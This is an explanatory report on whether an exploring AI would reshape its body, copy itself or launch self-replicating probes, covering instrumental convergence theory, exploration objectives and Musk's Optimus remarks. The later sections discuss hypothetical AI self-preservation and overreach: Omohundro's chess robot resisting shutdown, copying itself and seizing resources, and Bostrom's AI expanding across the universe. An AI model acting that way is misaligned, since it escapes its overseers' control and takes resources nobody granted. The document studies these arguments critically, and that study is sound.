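# Why an autonomous AI might change its physical form: robot bodies, distributed copies and self-replicating space probes

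## Goals, means and bodies: the background

An artificial intelligence (AI) that works through machines may have practical reasons to change them. It might rebuild its hardware, run on different hardware, work from many places at once, or build machines that copy themselves. The subject draws on philosophy, robotics, spacecraft engineering and the search for alien probes. An imaginary mission shows how these fields connect.

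A space agency sends an AI to a star ten light years away with the sole task of learning as much as possible about the planets there. The AI arrives in one spacecraft, which carries a telescope, a radio dish and a small reactor. One planet has an ocean beneath several kilometres of ice, which the telescope cannot see through. The dish transmits so slowly that most of what the AI records will never reach Earth. Getting an answer from the agency takes twenty years, so the AI has to decide for itself whether to keep the spacecraft as it is. If it does, it will learn little beyond what it can observe with a telescope from orbit. If it cuts the craft up for parts or mines an asteroid for metal, it could gain a drill and a bigger dish, but it could also wreck the spacecraft.

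Any reason this AI has to alter the spacecraft it arrived in must come from its task, combined with facts about ice, radio and distance, because nobody gave it a goal about spacecraft.

### Final goals and instrumental reasons

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Here, an agent wants something if it consistently picks the actions it expects to bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve a further goal.

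The AI in the example has an exploratory goal, which is a final goal of finding things out about the world. The goal is open-ended because it covers anything unknown about the planets. Answering a fixed list of questions would also be an exploratory goal, but the AI could finish it. The AI's reason to build a drill is instrumental. If a second probe landed on the ice with its own drill and shared the results, the AI would lose most of its reason to build one but would still have the same goal.

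Most later writers discuss the general claim in the form that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that several instrumental values are "convergent in the sense that their attainment would increase the chances" of an agent reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He proposes five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. The last two are the most directly relevant to bodies. An AI whose goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach (one of Bostrom's examples) and one whose goal is to map a buried ocean would both do better with good tools and plenty of metal.

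The thesis claims that certain things are useful to an agent and predicts that the agent will pursue them. The claim can be true even if the prediction is wrong, because an agent might not notice that a drill would help, or might decide that getting one would take too many resources. Bostrom allows for both. He expects more intelligent agents to recognise such reasons more reliably, and he says that a technology's benefits have to outweigh the resources and effort needed to obtain it and learn to use it. He adds that an observer could foresee which instrumental values an agent would pursue, but not the particular actions it would take. At most, then, the thesis supports a prediction that the AI will be interested in better equipment and more material, not that it will dismantle its spacecraft. Philosophers dispute how far even the weaker prediction holds.

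The thesis also doesn't imply that an AI will have an exploratory goal. Bostrom pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A very capable AI therefore need not be curious or kind. It could still collect a great deal of information as a means to something else, which might look much like exploration from outside. But unlike an AI with an exploratory goal, it would have no reason to continue once the information stopped being useful.

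### What counts as a body

In this report, an AI's body means all the hardware it uses to compute, sense, act and move, wherever the parts are. If a program in a data centre steers a walking robot over a radio link, its body includes the robot, the link and the data centre. Cutting the link would stop the AI from using the robot's legs, even if the robot were undamaged.

Software is also less tied to its hardware than an animal is to its body. A present-day language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which its operator can load onto thousands of machines at once. Every running copy starts out the same and then builds up its own record of what it has done. Bostrom argues that because software agents "can easily switch bodies or create exact duplicates of themselves", they need not place much instrumental value on preserving any particular physical object, but they would have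 reason to preserve their goals. He also suggests that in a population of programs that swap memories and skills, an observer might do better to track goals than to count individuals.

That reasoning has a material limit. A file can cross space at the speed of light if something at the other end can receive and run it, but a drill can't be transmitted. The AI at the distant star can copy itself in minutes onto any spare computer it brought along, but further copies have to wait until more computers are built. Its software may be easy to duplicate, but its sensors, motors and power supply are not, and they are much of the reason for an explorer to have a body.

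### Four kinds of change

The least drastic option is to alter the existing body. Engineers call it reconfiguration when a machine's shape, parts or arrangement changes. The AI might unfold its dish to a greater width, or remove a camera to make room for a radar that can probe the ice. Astronauts made a similar change to the Hubble Space Telescope when they replaced its cameras in orbit, although in that case people chose the change and carried it out.

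An AI can also move to another body, which leaves the old one unchanged. Suppose the spacecraft carries a lander with its own computer. The AI could send its program and memories down to the lander, start up there, and shut down the copy in orbit. Companies do the same thing when they transfer a model from old servers to new ones, usually without users noticing. An AI that moves loses any ability the new hardware lacks, which in this example includes observing from orbit.

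It could also skip the shutdown and run in several places at once, with one copy in orbit, another on the ice and a third on a relay satellite. The copies might work as parts of one system or as separate agents that share a goal, depending a good deal on how fast they can exchange signals. Either way, the machines the mission brought limit how many places the AI can occupy.

Building machines that copy themselves would remove that limit. A self-replicating probe, also known as a von Neumann probe, is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material found at its destination. The AI would send a mining machine to an asteroid, refine the metal, make every part of a second spacecraft, load its software and launch it. The most demanding requirement is that the second craft be able to do all of this again. A factory that makes a thousand drills is not self-replicating, and neither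 is a robot that assembles other robots from delivered parts. Software is already easy to copy, but the mine, the furnace and the chip plant are hard to reproduce.

The four can combine. An AI might turn its spacecraft into a factory, use it to build more spacecraft, and spread itself across all of them. The four are still worth distinguishing because the evidence for each differs greatly. Moving and copying software is routine, and laboratories have built machines that change their own shape, but self-replicating probes exist only in calculations.

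### How the idea developed

The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on self-reproducing automata in the late 1940s, and his book on them appeared in 1966, after his death. He studied the logic of such machines and gave no plan for a spacecraft. In 1960 the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell proposed that a distant civilisation might send messenger probes to other stars, where each would listen for radio signals and repeat them back to open a conversation. Frank Tipler combined the two ideas in 1980, according to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight. He proposed that a probe carrying a von Neumann machine could build its successors from local resources, and that the probes would then spread through the rest of the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species". Robert Freitas published an engineering design for a self-reproducing probe in the same year.

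Work on the motives of AI systems started much later and separately. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom adopted much of the idea but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

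Bostrom also connects the two lines of work in his 2012 paper. He names von Neumann probes among the technologies that a superintelligent AI without serious rivals would probably have reason to perfect, since they would let it reach material beyond the Solar System. He thus attributes the reason for launching the probes to the AI, rather than to the civilisation that built them, as Tipler had.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

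AI agents now carry out long software projects unaided, and general-purpose language models can control robots. No machine copies itself from raw material, and no AI has tried on its own initiative to build itself a new body.

Elon Musk has declared self-replication an aim. He runs Tesla, which makes a humanoid robot named Optimus, and the rocket company SpaceX, which in February 2026 acquired xAI, the developer of the AI model Grok. In a memo that month, quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that data centres in space would pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon" and eventually for expansion into the universe. On 2 February a user of the social network X asked whether this was how von Neumann probes begin. Musk replied the next day that it was, and that Optimus would be "the first Von Neumann machine", able to build "civilization by itself on any viable planet" (quoted in Shaikh, 2026, *Elon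 Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet*).

Musk returned to the subject in June, when Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft. According to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026), Musk answered that the first such probe would consist of "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels". Another of his posts, carried by Webull, specified about a million robots and a gigawatt of solar power, together "capable of replicating itself entirely from local materials". This is more sensible than putting one robot alone on a planet, because an entire industry has to reproduce. Power would still be tight, since a gigawatt shared among a million robots is one kilowatt each, and the same supply would have to run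 the mines, smelters and chip plants. Fraga (2026) reported in *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* that by October Musk was saying the Google co-founder Larry Page might be right that such probes could explore the galaxy by 2100.

Musk's more detailed remarks describe something much more limited than this. In a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February, he called robots that make robots a "recursive multiplicative exponential", meaning that improvements in AI, chips and hands would multiply one another while the robots also built more robots. But when Patel asked how much of the human work in a Tesla factory the coming version of Optimus could do, Musk guessed 10 to 20 per cent, perhaps more, and said he did not know. He added that the robot's parts have no existing supply chain. He proposed that factories on the Moon make solar cells and radiators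 from lunar soil and get their chips from Earth, at least at first. Under that arrangement, a base could grow only as long as Earth kept sending chips.

SpaceX's formal statements are even more guarded. Before selling its shares, the company warned investors in a filing that its plans for data centres in space and settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on unproven technologies and may never make money, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (April 2026). In August Musk told investors that SpaceX would build factories on the Moon and that robots would be "helpful with that" (Fortune, 2026). By then the company had not given a timeline or budget for the robots or said that they would be Optimus machines, according to eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon*.

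These are people's plans for machines, and they do not show that any AI has its own reason to multiply its bodies. Musk told Patel that Grok could organise Optimus robots and assign them the tasks needed to build a factory. If it did, Grok would be carrying out the plan of whoever gave the order. Its work would be evidence of skill, but not of whether it would prefer to have more robots.

At one point in the interview Musk does reason from the AI's side. He says that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and that nothing can do so unless it is curious and exists, so an AI with that mission would want intelligence to last longer and to increase in amount and variety. This is an instrumental argument of the kind Bostrom describes, with exploration as the final goal. It assumes that Grok itself has this goal, which Musk does not claim; he says that the AI will not necessarily adhere to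 its mission. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes understanding "the true nature of the universe" in the company's own mission, but stating a goal in a prospectus does not give it to a model. Better evidence would come from an AI that was told only to find things out, could choose its own means, and itself proposed the extra bodies because they would help it to learn.

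## What an exploring AI could gain from a different body

Whether extra bodies would help an AI learn depends on what it is trying to find out, because exploring can mean at least four things that require very different hardware.

### Four exploratory goals

Suppose the agency asks the AI at the distant star how long the third planet's day is, whether its air contains oxygen, and whether the ocean under the ice is salty. The AI needs only the instruments that will answer those questions. Its telescope may answer the first two, so only the ocean gives it a reason to drill. Once it has answered all three, it has no exploratory reason to build anything else. The agency does have to specify how certain the answers must be, because no instrument gives complete certainty and an AI without a stopping point could keep checking them forever.

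A broader goal is to reduce uncertainty in general. The AI assigns probabilities to rival descriptions of the planets and looks for observations that distinguish them. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits, and a yes-or-no question with even odds has one bit of entropy. If the AI starts with a fixed set of possible descriptions, it cannot remove more uncertainty than it began with, so this goal has an end too, though for a whole planet the AI may never get close to it.

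Whether an exploring AI would gain from a different body depends partly on how its goal is defined. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two mathematical versions of the goal. An information-seeking agent tries to discover which of the possible worlds it is in. An entropy-seeking agent tries to receive observations it cannot predict, so noise distracts it. It could spend its whole existence recording the clicks of a Geiger counter without needing a different body.

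Novelty-seeking runs into the same trouble with noise, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on a remedy since the early 1990s. Schmidhuber's *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)* describes an agent that keeps a model of everything it has observed and gets a reward whenever the model improves. If C is the number of bits a model needs to encode the agent's history, the reward for one step of learning is:

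reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for improving its model of the world, which is measured by comparing the old and new models on the same history of observations. In his example, the agent finds red boxes that each contain a new, easily learned pattern, and blue boxes that contain random noise. It learns to open the red ones, because noise never improves its model. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) explains that a dark room is no better than noise, because the agent soon predicts it perfectly and has nothing left to learn.

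This kind of curiosity gives an AI only a limited reason to acquire a body, because the AI can earn the reward by finding a better explanation of data it already has as well as by collecting new data. For example, no simple statistical method predicts the digits of π better than guesswork, but a short program computes all of them, and an AI could discover that program without leaving its computer. An AI with a large archive of unexplained observations might therefore acquire more processors before it acquires a drill to collect new samples.

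It is harder to say whether such curiosity ever runs out. Schmidhuber notes that the reward vanishes wherever the model becomes perfect, but in *Formal Theory of Fun and Creativity* (2010) he describes an agent "that never stops generating" surprising data. The answer depends on how the designers measure progress, as Mittal and Gupta (2026) show in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*. They measure it as the fall in a model's prediction error on a fixed test that the agent can neither choose nor alter. The intermediate errors cancel when the rewards are added up, so the total reward is the starting error minus the final error. Because error cannot fall below some minimum, that total is limited.

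The ceiling disappears if the agent is scored on data it selects itself, a method that overstated real progress about fortyfold in experiments with grid puzzles. It also disappears if the agent gains credit for improving but loses none for getting worse, because it can then forget and relearn the same thing indefinitely. Schmidhuber's formula uses the agent's own growing history, so the ceiling does not apply to it. An AI with that goal could explore indefinitely, but it might also raise its score by staying at home and choosing easy data.

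An AI whose goal is to visit every place has to travel, because telescopes and reasoning cannot substitute for a visit. It could visit every place in one planetary system, provided someone has specified how close counts as a visit. If the goal covers every place in the universe, one spacecraft cannot come close to finishing, so the AI always has a reason to build more. Few scientists would choose this goal, since the ten-thousandth similar boulder would teach them very little, but a carelessly worded instruction could give it to an AI.

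### How much an observation is worth

For the goals that concern knowledge, statisticians have a standard way to compare one instrument with another. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits it to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. The expected information gain of an observation is the uncertainty beforehand minus the average uncertainty left afterwards, where the average runs over every result the observation might produce. In the notation that Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) use in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, θ is the thing the observer wants to know, y is the result and H is entropy:

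expected information gain = H(θ) − average over y of H(θ given y)

Suppose an AI starts at even odds on whether a planet has life, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its telescope gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether or not there is life, one look leaves the AI 80 per cent sure. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, so the look provides 0.28 bits of information. A lander that is right 99 per cent of the time leaves only 0.08 bits and provides 0.92. If half of all landers crash before they transmit anything, the average information gained drops to 0.46 bits.

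The lander still gives more information per attempt, but it may give less per unit of cost. If a lander costs more than about 1.65 times as much as a telescope observation (0.46 divided by 0.28), the telescope gives more information for the money. For a lander that never crashed, the threshold would be 3.3 times. Hardware that has to reach another planet will usually cost far more than that, compared with a few hours of observing.

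The AI can also look again. How much it gains by doing so depends on why the telescope makes mistakes:

| Looks through the telescope | Total bits if each look errs independently | Total bits if every look repeats the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.28 |

If the errors come from random noise in the camera, they are independent, and two looks are worth as much as one lander that might not arrive. Ten looks are worth slightly more than a lander that is certain to arrive.

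The right-hand column describes systematic error. Suppose the telescope detects a gas that microbes give off, but volcanoes produce the same gas on one lifeless planet in five, and something destroys it on one inhabited planet in five. Repeated observations of the same planet then give the same reading, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error. After ten positive readings, an AI that wrongly treated the errors as independent would put the odds at about a million to one in favour of life, when the true odds were still four to one. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as the observer's model matches the process that produces the data.

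If an instrument's error is systematic, a second look repeats the same error and adds no information. A different body, such as a lander whose errors have other causes, would still add 0.65 bits if it arrived, or about 0.33 bits after allowing for crashes. A sensible AI might therefore look first and land only if the answer matters enough to justify landing.

AI systems already choose experiments by this measure. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes one that scores each possible experiment by how much it would reveal about which family of models fits the data and about the values of each model's parameters. The system then picks the highest-scoring experiment from a fixed range. An AI that could rebuild its body could widen that range.

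### More tools, more possible actions

In *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), the space engineer Andreas Hein and the science fiction writer Stephen Baxter sort AI probes into four types according to their mission.

An Explorer carries out a science programme that people wrote before launch, in a star system they had already studied from afar. It can make spare parts from stored designs. A Philosopher draws up its own programme. It notices the unexpected, forms hypotheses and tests them, and it can use some local material to build sub-probes or copies of itself. It might also send home a simulation of the star system for people to experiment on, or travel between probes as a signal. A Founder uses local material on a large scale, for instance to build a habitat for people or change a planet's climate. An Ambassador speaks for humanity if it meets aliens. The Explorer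 suits an AI with a fixed list of questions, and the Philosopher suits one that wants to reduce uncertainty or find new patterns. The Founder and the Ambassador mainly serve purposes other than exploration.

Hein and Baxter compare the types using a borrowed measure called pragmatic general intelligence, which adds up how well an agent can expect to do across many goals and environments. They argue that an Explorer trained on the Solar System would score close to zero in a place unlike it. They rank the Founder at least as high as the Philosopher because they assume the Founder has more goals and stricter safety conditions to meet. Their main argument about the Ambassador uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a system can prove about its own proofs, to conclude that the probe could not prove a more capable alien AI safe to deal with.

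The case for changing the body starts with the Explorer. With a 3D printer and a stock of raw material, it would have more possible actions than it has without a workshop. For example, it could make a wider aperture for its telescope and see finer detail.

Hein and Baxter give an example in which having more options could leave a spacecraft worse off. A new telescope with a wider aperture shifts the craft's centre of mass, so it burns more fuel and has a shorter working life. Over that life it may achieve less than it would have with the old telescope. They claim a sure improvement only when the new action yields more than the one it replaces and affects nothing else.

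The counterexample weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the harm comes from failing to predict the extra fuel use. An AI that foresaw it would leave the telescope alone, and the only drawback of having had the choice would be the weight of the printer. How much an AI gains from being able to change its body therefore depends on how well it can predict the effects of a change, which is difficult in a spacecraft because nearly every part affects the others. Whether it would act on such a gain is a separate question.

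Even with a printer, the Explorer is also limited to the designs it brought from home. A Philosopher has to create new ones, and for this Hein and Baxter suggest the "design Gödel machine" from Hein and Condat (2018), *Can Machines Design?* It extends Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. In the design version, one part of the program combines components according to a set of rules and gets feedback on the results. Another part searches for a proof that different rules, or a different order of design steps, would score higher, and the machine switches only when it finds such a proof. A probe that needed an airtight room might design an aluminium hull, simulate it and test a small prototype before using much metal.

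Requiring proof would prevent the aperture mistake only if the machine's axioms covered fuel and centre of mass. A proof about a spacecraft applies to the spacecraft and surroundings that the axioms describe, and a probe at an unexplored star lacks an accurate description. The design Gödel machine is also only a framework, and Hein and Condat leave a first working version to future work. Hein and Baxter add an open safety problem, since a machine of this kind could rewrite its own utility function, the formula that defines its goals.

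### Looking from a distance

If a telescope near home could answer the question, the AI would have no need of a body at the planet. The difficulty is the size of the telescope. Turyshev (2025), in *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-Like Exoplanets*, calculated what it would take to make a very coarse map, ten pixels by ten, of an Earth-sized planet ten parsecs (33 light years) away. Each pixel would cover about 0.85 millionths of an arcsecond. Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, and a wider opening blurs the image less. For visible light the formula is:

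diameter = 1.22 × wavelength ÷ angle

That comes to about 162 kilometres. Two linked telescopes 133 kilometres apart could separate equally fine details, but they would also have to gather enough light. A mirror of 100 square metres would collect only about four photons a second from the entire planet in the band of colours Turyshev used. He concludes that conventional methods fall short by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

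Astronomers' plans are far more modest. Astro2020, the survey that sets priorities for American astronomy, recommended a space telescope about six metres across, now known as the Habitable Worlds Observatory. Engineers are still comparing designs for parts of the mission. *Propulsion Systems for a Starshade Rendezvous Mission with the Habitable World Observatory* (2026) considers starshades, screens 35 and 60 metres wide that would fly far in front of the telescope to block a star's glare. Astronomers aim to identify the gases in a planet's air by splitting its light into a spectrum, though the planet would still appear as a single dot.

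A telescope could get much sharper images by using the Sun as a lens. The Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, and rays that graze its edge meet about 548 astronomical units away (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). In *Direct High-Resolution Imaging of Earth-like Exoplanets with the Solar Gravitational Lens*, Turyshev (2026) simulated a one-metre telescope at 650 AU observing a copy of the Earth 30 parsecs away. The planet's image would be 1.3 kilometres wide, so the spacecraft would have to move through it and record one point at a time. Recording a grid of 128 by 128 points, with half an hour at each, would take one spacecraft about 341 days of observing.

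Starting from an Apollo 17 photograph of the Earth, he recovered features roughly 200 to 230 kilometres across, which is enough detail to show continents, even though the Sun's outer atmosphere supplied some 77,000 times as many photons as the planet. He says explicitly that the simulation does not establish that a mission is feasible, since it leaves out propulsion and communications and uses simplified clouds.

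Getting there is a large part of the problem. The fastest probes so far have left the Solar System at 3 to 4 AU a year, and at that speed the trip would take 160 to 220 years. To arrive in 20 years, a craft would have to average 154 kilometres a second, according to Turyshev's *Propulsion Trades for a 2035–2040 Solar Gravitational Lens Mission* (2026). He estimates that a craft with a nuclear reactor and electric engines would take at least 27 to 33 years, and its power and propulsion system would need a demonstration first.

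Once in position, the telescope could hardly turn to another target. *Ultra-High-Resolution Astronomy with the Solar Gravitational Lens* (2026) calculates that pointing it one degree away would mean moving it about 11.3 AU sideways. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) therefore treats such a mission as a project that would take generations and would depend on astronomers first finding a planet that justifies it.

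The solar lens is a substitute for travelling to the stars, but it also gives an AI a reason to have more bodies. An AI that wanted maps of a thousand planetary systems would need about a thousand telescopes, scattered around the Sun. Several craft observing the same planet could share the scanning and finish sooner. The journey would still be far easier than an interstellar one, since 650 AU is about a four-hundredth of the distance to the nearest star.

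### What only presence can provide

A telescope at 650 AU cannot answer some questions about a planet. *Interstellar Probes* (2019) argues that certain investigations must be done up close, and *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (Crawford, 2017) specifies which. Determining a planet's internal structure requires seismometers and local measurements of gravity and magnetism. Dating its past requires rock samples and precise counts of their isotopes. Reconstructing its geological history requires images with kilometre-scale detail, about 200 times finer than the map in Turyshev's simulation, and chemical analysis of the surface and preferably the subsurface. A telescope might detect volcanic gases, but it could not show whether the volcanoes came from moving plates or plumes of hot rock, or how long they had been erupting.

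The search for life is a real example of the systematic error in the telescope example. Crawford quotes the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who argues that without knowing a planet's geology, observers cannot tell gases made by life from gases made by rock, "regardless of the resolving power of the telescope". Observers could also miss life that exists. If Darwin, a proposed space observatory, had been pointed at the Earth more than 2.3 billion years ago, it might have found no sign of life, because microbes were already there but oxygen had not yet built up in the air. Even if a telescope did confirm that a planet had life, it could not reveal that life's biochemistry, cells or fossils.

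Being on the planet also lets an AI run experiments. A telescope can only observe, but a machine on the surface can heat a sample, add nutrients to it, or set off a small charge and time the echoes. In the imaginary mission, a drill could bring up water from the buried ocean for testing.

Some visits would teach an explorer much more than others. Crawford ranks missions by difficulty and scientific return, from flybys through orbiters and landers to sample return. The early flybys of Mars photographed a landscape like the Moon's and gave little hint of the varied geology that later missions found. A probe passing at a tenth of the speed of light would have far less time to observe. Once a craft has slowed down from such a speed, landing takes very little extra energy, so Crawford advises designers to include landers. He estimates that a detailed study of a whole planetary system would need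 a payload of around 100 tonnes. Turyshev (2025) agrees that a platform within 0.1 AU of the target planet could in principle get images that distant telescopes cannot, but he judges it far beyond current propulsion, autonomy and communications.

Crawford sees no realistic prospect of bringing samples back from another star on any reasonable timescale, so a probe would have to do the laboratory work itself. It could carry instruments for every question that people thought of before launch, or the AI could build instruments on arrival, once it has seen enough of the planet to know which ones it needs.

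## Would such an AI act on these reasons?

An AI that has seen the ice and could make a drill has a reason to make one, but it might not do so. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that other writers often treat as one: that something would help an agent reach its goal, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

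The advantages of telescopes, landers and drills support only the claim that a different body would help. To predict that an AI will change its body, one needs an argument with four premises:

1. A different body would serve the AI's goal better than the one it has.
2. The change is available to the AI, and its gain exceeds its cost and risk.
3. Nothing else the AI values, and no constraint on it, outweighs that gain.
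4. The AI plans in this way and acts on its plans.

If all four conditions are true, the AI will change its body. It can do so without harming anyone. For example, an AI that builds one drill on an empty planet meets all four.

### The case that it would

The best-known example in favour is a robot whose only goal is to play chess, described by Omohundro (2009) in *AGI-08 Talk*. Once it is capable enough, it can change its own software and hardware. A faster processor would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. It would also resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines, and take resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy. Omohundro compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

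A bad change would last as long as a good one. If the robot accidentally altered its own goal, it would pursue the wrong goal from then on. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely and state its goal explicitly before it modifies anything.

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to other stars. Once an AI had built and launched one successful self-replicating probe, the probe's descendants could gradually collect the resources of much of the observable universe with little further effort from the AI, so even small benefits would justify expansion. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to defend the planet or build computers to work out how best to run it.

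In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express the argument about resources mathematically. They divide the universe into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and the resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there. They represent space travel with regions that the agent cannot affect until it has used the resources needed to reach them. The agent's total score is the sum of the values it places on the final states of all the regions.

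An agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes its score. In the model, a plan in a region is a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything it uses and produces something extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if those extra resources would let an indifferent agent do better elsewhere than it possibly could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region. If it could lose at most 5 points by spoiling the region, and could gain 8 points elsewhere with what it took, it would still take the resources.

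Unlike the chess robot, an AI with an open-ended exploratory goal would care about asteroids, because each one holds some record of how its planetary system formed. Smelting an asteroid destroys that record, so the AI might survey it before mining, or choose one that closely resembles others it has already studied. It would still mine an asteroid if it could learn more by using the metal for a drill than by studying the intact rock.

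### Whether a different body would help

When the AI's goal is known, an engineer can check the first premise directly by working out what equipment the goal requires. But designers can be wrong about what goal their training has produced, so the goal may be uncertain. Omohundro and Bostrom's more general claim, that better equipment helps with nearly any goal, matters most in that case.

The general claim is hard even to state precisely. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For instance, a risky lander might raise the amount an AI can expect to learn on average while raising the chance that it learns nothing. Whether the lander promotes the goal of learning depends on which of these measures counts.

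Many writers support the general claim by citing a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. As Thorstad explains it, the theorem concerns an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward. To represent uncertainty about the agent's goal, Turner and colleagues rearrange the rewards among the states and count how many arrangements favour each choice.

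For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting itself down permanently and entering a room where it can settle in one of two places. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three final states. In four of them, the highest reward is in the room, so a patient agent would enter it. In the other two, it would shut down. The theorem extends this to larger networks of states. If one choice leads to a copy of everything that a second leads to, and perhaps more, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second.

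This is a reason to keep options open, but not always a reason to rebuild. An AI that cuts up its telescope to make a drill gains some options and loses others. Neither set necessarily contains a copy of the other, and if neither does, the theorem does not rank them.

Thorstad also objects that the count depends on how the modeller draws the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem now favours going there. A sensible agent would presumably see little difference between counting sheep forever and shutting down. If so, the number of states was also a poor guide to its behaviour in the original example.

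In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to satisfy the agent, and that how much it wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another. Under these assumptions, an agent making a one-off decision is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. But he does find three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that allow more choices later.

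J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" does not find a general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or even surviving. In one of its examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives it gets the same choice again. A bias towards options that leave more choices later makes the agent more likely to play.

A reader of an earlier draft by Gallow objected that his models leave out the actions in dispute. Acquiring technology is useful because of what an agent can do with it later, and a one-off decision leaves no opportunity to use it. The reader proposed a world lasting a million steps, in which an agent could gain intelligence, tools and resources early and use them later, and expected most random goals to favour doing so. Gallow answered that his result also applies to an agent that chooses a complete plan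 at the start and sticks to it, since such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. More of the possible plans begin by gaining power, which makes the agent more likely to start that way, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He said he did not know which effect would be larger.

This dispute matters less for an explorer, because its goal is not random. Gallow himself suggests that objections to his argument should focus on how he spreads probabilities over desires. An AI that wants to know whether the ocean is salty will value nearly all the outcomes in which it finds out, so we can infer a great deal about how much it wants the others from how much it wants one of them. If only a drill can reach the water, this AI has a clear reason to prefer the drill to an arbitrary alternative.

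Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about or make more or less probable. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. Information an agent can get without giving anything up never reduces its power in this sense, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. But most real choices give up some possibilities in exchange for others, and then there may be no way to say which option gives more power.

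Tarsney proves this by comparing two abilities in a case with ten possible outcomes. One lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to one in four, leaving the other nine at one in twelve each. The table shows the chance that the agent gets an outcome it likes.

| What the agent likes | If it can rule out one outcome | If it can favour one outcome |
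|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| One of the ten outcomes | 11% | 25% |

Ruling out the one bad outcome works better for an agent that is easy to please, while a hard-to-please agent does better by favouring the one good outcome. Bodies can differ in the same way. Thick shielding protects a spacecraft from disaster, while a fragile drill gives it a chance at one prized discovery. An observer who didn't know the AI's goal could not say which it would build. The general thesis is therefore weak support for any particular change of body, and any argument for one has to rest on the AI's goal.

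### Whether the gain exceeds the cost

An AI can have reasons to want a new body and still decide that getting one is not worth the effort. Gallow writes that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also thinks an agent has to consider how likely failure is and how bad it would be. Bostrom accepts part of this. He says that agents without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find that getting more is not worth the effort, and that an agent arriving late may find that rivals have already taken everything.

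Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would face much smaller drawbacks than humans do. He replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply if nothing is known about those desires, but it is much weaker for an explorer. An AI that wants to learn about a planet loses something whenever it uses up fuel, metal or observing time, and an engineer can estimate how many observations each would have allowed. Greater skill might well reduce how much the AI uses, but not to zero.

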